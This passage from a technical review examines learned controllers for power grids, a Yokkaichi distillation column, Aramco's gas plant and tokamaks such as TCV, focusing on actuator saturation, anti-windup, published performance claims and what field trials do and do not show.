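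Neither theorem includes an actuator limit. A clipped command stops rising at the limit, which breaks the condition on the curves. A large enough disturbance also leaves no feasible equilibrium. Suppose the inverters in the example grid above now use a PI rule with gains of 80 MW per hertz and 20 MW per hertz per second. The grid loses 20 MW for one minute, so the inverters run at their 10 MW limit and the frequency stays about 0.5 Hz low. By the end of that minute, the stored term alone has grown to about 590 MW.

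When the lost generation returns, the inverters stay at full power for another 56 seconds and push the frequency 0.5 Hz too high. With conditional integration, they come off full power in less than half a second and the frequency overshoots by less than 0.01 Hz. A learned curve g would change these times, but it can't prevent s from growing.

Jiang and colleagues use a related design in which the stored term also responds to differences in marginal cost between generators, so that the generators restore the frequency at the lowest cost. Their learned curve also has to be strictly increasing. In *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation*, Yu, Bansal and colleagues (2026) derive this requirement from an optimization problem and mention operational constraints only as a possible extension. Anyone who builds one of these controllers therefore has to add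 anti-windup and test the result, because the published proof doesn't cover the modified controller.

*Projected integral control of impedance passive nonlinear systems* (2025) describes a method that may close this gap. The method keeps the integral term within a permitted range at all times, which provides built-in anti-windup, and it also relies on passivity. The paper covers conventional integral control, so extending the method to learned curves would need a new proof.

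### Designs that treat the limits directly

Recent grid research includes anti-windup, but mostly for conventional controllers. *Stability and convergence of multi-converter systems using projection-free power-limiting droop control* (2026) analyzes droop controllers with added limiters that act when an inverter reaches its power limit. *Enhanced Fault Ride-Through Grid Forming with Transient Synchronisation Stability and Current Saturation* (2025) adds anti-windup feedback because the voltage controller's integrator can diverge while the current is saturated. *Data-Driven Control Of Power Converters* (2025) fits a PI controller with anti-windup to recorded data and finds that the data have to include saturation. Lawrence and colleagues found the same with their PID tuner.

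Batteries make windup more likely in secondary control because they often run full or empty, as *A Data-driven Nonlinear Recharge Controller for Energy Storage in Frequency Regulation* (2021) points out. The paper counters windup with back-calculation on the grid operator's integrator, using separate terms for generators and batteries, so the method works for every limit in the table above.

A penalty can also wind up while the controller runs. The controller in *Online Feedback Optimization of Energy Storage to Smooth Data Center Grid Impacts* (2026) has no learned policy. It adjusts batteries near a data center and keeps a multiplier for each voltage limit. If a battery saturates before the voltage is back in range, the multiplier keeps growing without any effect, so the software discards the latest update while the battery is at its limit.

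As published, this rule discards decreases in the multiplier as well as increases. A multiplier large enough to hold the battery at its limit might then keep it there after the voltage has recovered, unless another part of the optimization moves the battery first. Discarding only the increases would avoid this risk.

Two learned designs build the limits into training. *Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing* (2026) calculates the range of battery power that meets every limit and lets the policy choose a point within it:

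battery power = lowest allowed + ½(a + 1) × (highest allowed − lowest allowed)

where a is the policy's output, between −1 and 1. Suppose a solar plant's output falls from 10 to 4 MW in a minute, and the total sent to the grid may change by only 1 MW. The battery has to supply between 5 and 7 MW. If it can deliver at most 6, the range is 5 to 6 MW, and an output of 0 selects 5.5. If the battery can deliver only 4 MW, no choice meets the ramp limit, and the software needs a separate rule for that case.

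In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use wind turbines to support the frequency of a small grid. An optimizer first computes good commands for many disturbances, with limits on the frequency, the size of the command and its rate of change. Each command sequence must end at zero because the extra energy comes from the turbine's rotor and is available only briefly. A network then learns to imitate these commands under a Lyapunov condition.

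The network only approximates the optimizer, so it can exceed limits that the optimizer stayed within. The abstract states that the turbines "always maintain frequency deviations within predefined safety bounds", but the list of contributions states only that deviations stay close to those bounds. The turbine's own limits should therefore remain active.

A grid can also recover from one saturated device if the others have enough spare capacity. *Data-driven Communication and Control Design for Distributed Frequency Regulation with Black-box Inverters* (2025) offers no theoretical guarantee that commands stay within limits. In its simulation, one battery saturated immediately, the other inverters increased their output, and the frequency still returned to nominal, though more slowly.

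### Voltage control against conventional rules

Learned voltage controllers use the same kinds of constraint as cooling controllers. Most add a fixed penalty for voltage violations to the reward, and *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) notes that the size of this penalty is hard to choose. Some studies use an adaptive multiplier or a safety layer instead. The review *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) also lists several voltage controllers that use monotone networks to guarantee stability.

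*PowerZooJax* (2026) provides a rare direct comparison that includes violation counts. Its learned controllers are separate policies trained together using PPO, a standard algorithm. In conditions like those in training, all methods had almost no violations, and plain PPO reduced power losses by 3.8 percent compared with no control. The table shows the average number of steps with a violation per 48-step episode in two harder tests.

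| Method | "Tightening" test | Higher load |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 8.73 | 0.93 |
| PPO with an adaptive multiplier | 7.94 | 0.83 |
| Conventional voltage droop | 5.97 | 0.33 |
| Plain PPO | 4.91 | 0.23 |

Plain PPO had 18 percent fewer violation steps than droop control in the first test. The version designed to respect constraints did worse than both, possibly because violations were too rare in training to change the multiplier much. A constrained training method therefore does not necessarily produce a safer controller in new conditions.

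*Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (Wang, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compares droop control with a learned policy that controls charging hubs for electric vehicles on a simulated network with 34 connection points. The two performed comparably in normal conditions. Under aggressive overloading, the policy's voltage recovery was within 10 percent of droop control's, while it prioritized keeping the vehicles charged and available.

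Safety layers can make training easier. *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) compared a policy trained with a safety layer, which corrects unsafe commands, with two policies trained on penalties alone. The policy with the layer learned faster and came closer to the best possible result. Operators shouldn't remove the layer after training, as with any safety filter used during training.

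### Contests on slower switching decisions

RTE, the operator of France's transmission grid, launched the Learning to Run a Power Network contests in 2019. Contestants submit a program that runs a simulated transmission grid in five-minute steps. It can change how lines connect at substations, switch lines on or off, and adjust generators within their ramp limits. If the program leaves a line overloaded for too long, the line disconnects. Its power then moves to other lines, which can overload in turn and cause a blackout.

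The contests show that learned policies can help when there are a very large number of possible switching actions. Several successful entries combined learning with hand-written rules. They left the grid alone until a line came close to its limit, used a trained policy to shortlist actions, simulated the results, and carried out the best action. After each action, the program has to wait before changing the same equipment again, much as a chiller has to stay off for a minimum time before it restarts.

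The simulator calculates a new steady state at each step, so it leaves out everything that happens in between, including frequency swings, inverter dynamics and fast voltage loops. A contest score therefore provides no evidence about overshoot or windup in those loops, and a switching action that looks safe at the next step could still cause a dangerous transient.

*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) addresses similar switching decisions outside the contests. It uses a language model to improve the examples the policy learns from. Without intervention, the monthly share of voltage violations ranged from 1.5 to 4.3 percent, and with the learned policy it stayed below 0.5 percent. This comparison doesn't show whether the policy would do better than a human operator or a conventional optimizer.

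### Trials on real grids

There is little field evidence, and the learned frequency and voltage controllers described above ran only on simulated grids. The closest hardware result in this reference comes from Schindler and colleagues' electric-motor test bench, which had no grid frequency to regulate.

Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020) describe the best-known trial in a dispatch center in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-Time Power Grid Operation and Control*. They installed a prototype in the control center of the State Grid company in Jiangsu, in eastern China. The prototype exchanged data with the center's energy management system every five minutes and computed commands to keep voltages in range and reduce transmission losses.

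The evaluation consists of numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid. It is evidence that a learned policy can produce useful advice from live data within a second, but not that the policy operated equipment without a person. A snapshot can't show how the grid responds after a command, so the evaluation did not test overshoot or recovery from saturation.

Closed-loop tests could reasonably start with a single grid battery. The operator could run the saturation-and-release test with an artificial cap during an ordinary frequency deviation, while other plants keep the grid stable. The recording would show whether the battery's command returns promptly, which no published grid result has shown for a learned controller on real equipment.

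## The record in industrial plants and fusion devices

A learned controller has operated two valves at a Japanese chemical plant for more than four years. In fusion experiments, learned controllers have driven magnetic coils for up to a few seconds at a time. The plant has the longer record, but the fusion teams have published much more about tracking errors, actuator limits and failures.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

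The ENEOS Materials plant, which belonged to JSR until April 2022, makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. One of its distillation columns separates butadiene from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Waste heat from other parts of the plant supplies some of the column's heat, and steam supplies the rest. More heat boils off more liquid, so a change in the heat supply changes the liquid level. Swings in that level can reduce product quality.

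Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the level and use as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa, which supplies control systems and developed the learned controller, sponsored the article.

Yokogawa (2022) writes in its press release on the first field test that PID control copes poorly with several disturbances at once and with frequent changes of target, and that model-based control has trouble with rapid vaporization and large changes in the raw material. Plant staff recall in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that they had tried and failed to automate the valves with conventional methods. These accounts include no data from the failed attempts, so they can't show whether a better conventional design would have worked.

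### From simulator to valves

Yokogawa trained the controller on a simulated plant, using a reinforcement learning method it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Training took about 30 trials, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, a Chemical Processing article by a Yokogawa vice president. Lakhani and colleagues' PID tuner needed 2,000 episodes to tune three gains. Training on only 30 or so trials saves time but can cover few rare conditions. If a tenth of the trials forced saturation, as in Lawrence and colleagues' training, the controller would encounter it about three times.

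In the first plan, which Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency outlined in March 2021, the controller would only advise operators and had no direct access to the valves. Its output had to stay within the equipment's safe operating range, and the interlocks, which block or shut down unsafe operations, remained independent of it. The same document describes a planned system from ENEOS Corporation and Preferred Networks that would control a plant directly. That system had to warn operators when the plant left the range covered in training, a safeguard that would suit any learned controller.

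At Yokkaichi, engineers first compared the controller's choices with past operating data, including its responses to earlier problems. Operators then reviewed its live recommendations for six months and manually entered the ones they accepted. When the team could not explain the controller's behavior or see a clear energy benefit, they retrained it. The controller operated the valves itself only after this review, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks active.

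Operators could switch the controller off at any time, but they would then have to adjust these two valves by hand every 15 minutes. After four years of automatic operation, they may be out of practice. Such a plant needs to rehearse manual control, just as other plants need to test their fallback controllers.

### Results and adoption

The field test ran for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, and ended for scheduled maintenance. The project had set a minimum of 30 days. Operators used to adjust the valves every 15 minutes, which would have meant about 3,360 adjustments over the test. Control Global reports that operators never took over from the controller and that no product fell outside its specification.

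The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the column already made good product most of the time, with occasional brief upsets. If upsets occurred once every 35 days on average under manual operation, a 35-day run would have a 37 percent chance of having none.

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of further operation. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable control through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C and 40 percent less steam than under manual control. The saving applies to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not to the whole plant's steam use. The comparison with manual control doesn't show how the controller compares with PID or model-predictive control.

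Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the controller changed. The 2023 release says the same model could stay in use after equipment changes during maintenance. The later case study describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the maintenance shutdown. Both can be true if the old version still worked and the team replaced it anyway. In that case, the 35-day test and the following year are evidence about two different controllers.

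Plant staff say the current controller keeps the level within 5 percent of its target, and they want to reduce this to 2 percent. They give no figure for manual control, so it is unclear how much steadier the level has become. In 2026, a manager at ENEOS Materials told a Yokogawa conference that the controller had run for more than four years without "model-related problems".

### A claimed improvement over PID

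Yokogawa's white paper *Reinforcement Learning AI Drives Chemical Processing* claims that reinforcement learning shortened settling time by 65 percent compared with PID control and extended equipment life by reducing overshoot. The comparison probably comes from a process other than the one at Yokkaichi, because operators, not PID loops, had been running the two valves there.

One candidate for independent tests is the laboratory rig that Yokogawa used in a 2019 experiment. Water flows through three tanks in turn, the controller regulates the level in the lowest, and the rig can disturb the flow at random. A laboratory can saturate the valve on such a rig repeatedly without risking any product.

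The claim of 65 percent faster settling means little without the PID controller's settings. In this reference's first worked example, adding only conditional integration to a PI controller without anti-windup cut its settling time by 62 percent and nearly eliminated its overshoot. The learned controller could therefore appear faster mainly because the PID controller had no anti-windup. A fair test would compare the learned controller's response curves with those of a tuned PID controller with anti-windup, for both a small step and a recovery from saturation.

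### Aramco's gas plant

Yokogawa has since deployed the same method at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Gas Processing News, *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*, 2025). Several coordinated controllers run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. The unit absorbs these gases in a liquid called an amine, then heats the amine with steam to release them.

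According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, Yokogawa trained the controllers in a simulator and introduced them in three phases. It connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. A detailed evaluation was under way at the time of the announcement.

Cook (2025) reports 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam use and about 5 percent less power use since installation. The amine and steam savings may have the same cause, because circulating less amine takes less steam. Using less amine can bring the gas closer to its purity limit, and the percentages don't show how much margin remains.

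When several controllers run one unit and one valve reaches its limit, the process changes for the controllers that operate the other valves. Engineers should therefore test the controllers together, saturating and releasing each valve in turn while all the controllers are active.

The performance figures for both plants come from Yokogawa or its customers:

| Figure | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|
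| 40% less steam, Yokkaichi | Manual control | Vendor and plant owner |
| Level within 5% of target, Yokkaichi | No earlier figure | Plant staff, in the vendor's case study |
| 65% shorter settling time | PID control, process unclear | Vendor |
| 10–15% less amine and steam, Fadhili | Before installation | Vendor |
| About 5% less power, Fadhili | Before installation | Vendor |

### Coil limits in a tokamak

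A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas. Coils around the ring control the plasma's position and shape. A coil with inductance L and resistance R follows

L dI/dt = V − R I

where V is the voltage of its power supply and I is its current. The voltage limit therefore acts as a rate limit on the current, and the coil's current rating acts as a position limit. For example, a 200-volt supply can change the current in a 10-millihenry coil by at most about 20 amperes per millisecond. A change of 1,000 amperes takes at least 50 milliseconds.

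Saturation is more dangerous here than in a cooling plant. Tall, narrow plasmas hold heat better, but they are unstable in the vertical direction. In the simplest model, a displacement z follows

dz/dt = γz − b u, with u between −1 and 1

where γ is the growth rate and b is the strongest correction the coil can deliver. If z exceeds b/γ, the plasma keeps moving away even at full voltage. If a coil can recover the plasma from 2 cm at a growth rate of 150 per second, it can recover it from only about 2 mm at 1,400 per second. A saturated cooling valve makes a room warm for a while, but a saturated coil can lose the plasma altogether.

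### Direct control of the coils at TCV

The best-documented case is the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a single neural network that set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times per second. The network took magnetic sensor readings and coil currents as input, without first reconstructing the plasma's shape. A conventional controller created the plasma and handed control to it at a set time.

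The team trained the network in a simulator that included measurement noise, delays and voltage offsets in the power supplies, and varied the plasma's properties between runs. If a coil current or another quantity went outside its operating limits, the simulated run ended with a large penalty. The team then used the trained network on TCV without further tuning.

The aim in the basic test was to keep the plasma current within 5 kA of its target and the boundary within 2 cm. The root-mean-square errors on the real machine were smaller than that in all five experiments below:

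| Experiment | Plasma current error | Shape error |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence of changes | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Tall, unstable plasma | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Externally heated plasma | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Reversed D shape | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| "Snowflake" shape | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

The team calculated the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements after each experiment, with a typical accuracy of about 1 cm, so differences of a few millimeters between controllers may not be meaningful. The errors also measure distance from a target rather than improvement over TCV's conventional controller.

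In one fault, a power supply could get stuck at zero current if the requested voltage was too low when the coil current changed direction. The team penalized currents near zero in training, and the network learned to raise the voltage when crossing zero. This approach works only for known faults, because the simulator has to include the fault or the reward has to discourage the conditions that cause it.

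Degrave and colleagues acknowledge a steady-state error in some quantities, such as the plasma's elongation, and state that their training does not guarantee that the plasma will survive. They recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock for any tokamak that cannot tolerate a sudden loss of the plasma.

### An averaged error signal

The network had no memory, so it could not accumulate error. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, addressed this by adding the average plasma current error since the start of the run to the network's inputs:

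average[t] = (e[1] + e[2] + … + e[t]) / t

In simulation, adding the signal considerably reduced the lasting error in the plasma current but slightly increased the shape error. The team compared three training runs with the signal and three without it. The experiments on TCV did not isolate the signal's effect, so its benefit on the real machine is unknown.

Averaging the error instead of summing it limits windup but can leave a steady-state error, as with the averaged violations in constrained training. The proportional controller in the first section, with a gain of 2, left an error of a third of the setpoint. Adding the average error, also with a gain of 2, would reduce this only to a fifth of the setpoint, whereas adding the sum would remove it.

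The average also responds more slowly as time passes. In a one-second discharge, a 1 kA error during the last tenth of a second raises the average by only 0.1 kA. In a cooling plant that has run for a year, a 1 °C error lasting a day would raise it by less than 0.003 °C. The average may therefore suit short experiments, but it should not replace integral action in a plant that runs continuously.

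Tracey and colleagues mention a plain sum of the errors and a decaying average as alternatives. The decaying average keeps responding to new errors but levels off when the error is constant. The sum would need anti-windup for periods when a coil is at its limit.

### Errors before and after

Tracey and colleagues also changed the reward so that it reached its maximum only at zero shape error. The original was at its maximum for any error up to 5 mm, so reducing the error further did not increase the reward. In simulation, the change cut the average shape error from 5.7 to 2.0 mm.

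The real machine gave a different ranking. The table compares three controllers, each tested in one discharge on TCV:

| Controller | Shape error, simulated | Shape error, TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated training software, original reward | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The stricter reward halved the simulated error compared with the updated controller, but the error on TCV was 24 percent larger. The TCV error started low and grew during the discharge. The team suspects that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range covered in training. The averaged signal could not have corrected this drift, because it tracks only the plasma current.

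In a second test, the controller had to bring two X-points (places where the plasma boundary crosses itself) close together. The error in their positions was 1.74 cm, down from 3.66 cm in an earlier discharge. The text reports a 59.7 percent reduction, but these two values give 52 percent.

The more accurate controller then lost the plasma 0.58 seconds after taking over. The vertical oscillations grew and the boundary kept switching between the two X-points. The published error covers only the time before this happened, so the discharge counts as an improvement in accuracy even though it failed. An acceptance test needs to report survival separately from tracking error.

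### Other tokamaks

*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes learned policies that commanded 18 coils on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. In one early discharge, the policy kept the plasma's center in place, but the outer boundary moved much closer to the wall. The plasma pressure was higher than in the reference discharge, and the policy produced 15 percent less total coil current. This resembles the case of the memoryless cooling policy with a dirty coil.

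The team then trained new policies with a better treatment of plasma pressure. In most of 11 later discharges, one of these policies kept the average shape error below 1.2 cm. That figure covers only the last 100 milliseconds of each policy's operation, so it excludes the handover.

DIII-D's coils also share wiring, so the current in some coils can affect how much the power supplies can deliver to others. Engineers sometimes rewire the coils for a new plasma shape, and each policy works with only one wiring arrangement. Rewiring should therefore require a new approval, as should replacing a valve in a cooling plant.

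Among these studies, only Xing and colleagues directly compared a learned controller with PID control on a real machine. Their earlier simulation limited the coil to 190 volts in either direction and defined overshoot as the largest error at any time. By that definition, overshoot was 37.9 mm for PID control and 36.8 mm for the learned policy, with or without integral action. These nearly identical values probably reflect the plasma's starting offset and are little evidence of whether it passed its target.

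On the real EXL-50U tokamak, a learned policy took over in more than ten discharges. In seven of them, the team compared 100 milliseconds of PID control with the next 100 milliseconds of learned control. Both controllers typically kept the average error between 1 and 5 mm, and the learned policy used less voltage in all seven. PID control always came first, so changes in the plasma during the discharge could have affected the comparison.

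In one of these discharges, the plasma current began to fall 100 milliseconds after the takeover. The plasma then drifted from its target and the oscillations grew. This happened just after the comparison window, so the average errors don't include it. The team attributes the drift and growing oscillations to a mismatch between the changing plasma and the fixed policy.

Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, trained a policy for a simulation of the EAST tokamak. The policy commands changes in the coil currents, and the software limits the size of each change and the total current. In three example runs, the largest coil current was between 10.4 and 11.1 kA, below the 12.5 kA limit.

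Accumulating these changes did not remove the steady-state error. In two of the runs, the plasma current settled about 2 kA below its target, and in the third it settled 13 kA above. As in Weber and colleagues' design, the controller accumulates the network's output rather than the error.

In the study's 1,024 simulated tests, the policy formed the intended type of plasma in 86 percent of cases but kept it to the end in only 58 percent. At the highest target currents, it kept the plasma to the end in 28 percent. The team believes some of those targets were physically impossible or beyond the machine's capabilities, which the controller can't correct.

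### Failures, overrides and missing reports

During the 35-day test at Yokkaichi, operators phoned a member of staff several times to ask whether they could stop the controller. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not considered. The test still counts as having had no manual takeover, and the official results don't show the operators' doubts. A trial should record such requests, along with the valve positions and level at the time, because they may point to unusual commands before anything goes wrong.

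The difference in what the two projects disclose is large:

| | Yokkaichi column | TCV tokamak |
|---|---|---|
| Time under learned control | More than four years | About a second per discharge |
| Tracking | Level within 5% of target | Errors and time traces for current and shape |
| Limits | Rule-based limits, without values | Coil-current limits and power-supply faults described |
| Comparison | Manual control | Targets and earlier learned controllers |
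| Failures | No "model-related problems" | One lost plasma, with the time and sequence of events |

Degrave and colleagues also released the experimental data behind their figures, so other engineers can check the errors. For Yokkaichi, outsiders have to rely on summaries. "Model-related problems" is a narrow category, since it may exclude failed sensors, stuck valves and interventions by the rule-based limits. Vendors have little reason to announce trials that a customer abandoned, so the published deployments probably give too favorable a picture.

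Even a complete record of four years without an accident would be weak evidence of safety. If accidents happen at random at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is

P = e^(−λT)

A plant that averages 0.75 accidents per year, or one every 16 months, still has a 5 percent chance of running for four years without one. Four accident-free years therefore rule out only higher rates than that, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show by experience alone that accidents happen less than once in a thousand years, the plant would have to run for about 3,000 years without one.

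The calculation also covers the whole plant, including its operators and interlocks. If an interlock blocks a dangerous command, there is no accident to record. Counts of interlock trips, manual shutdowns and commands cut off by the rule-based limits would therefore be better evidence about the controller itself.
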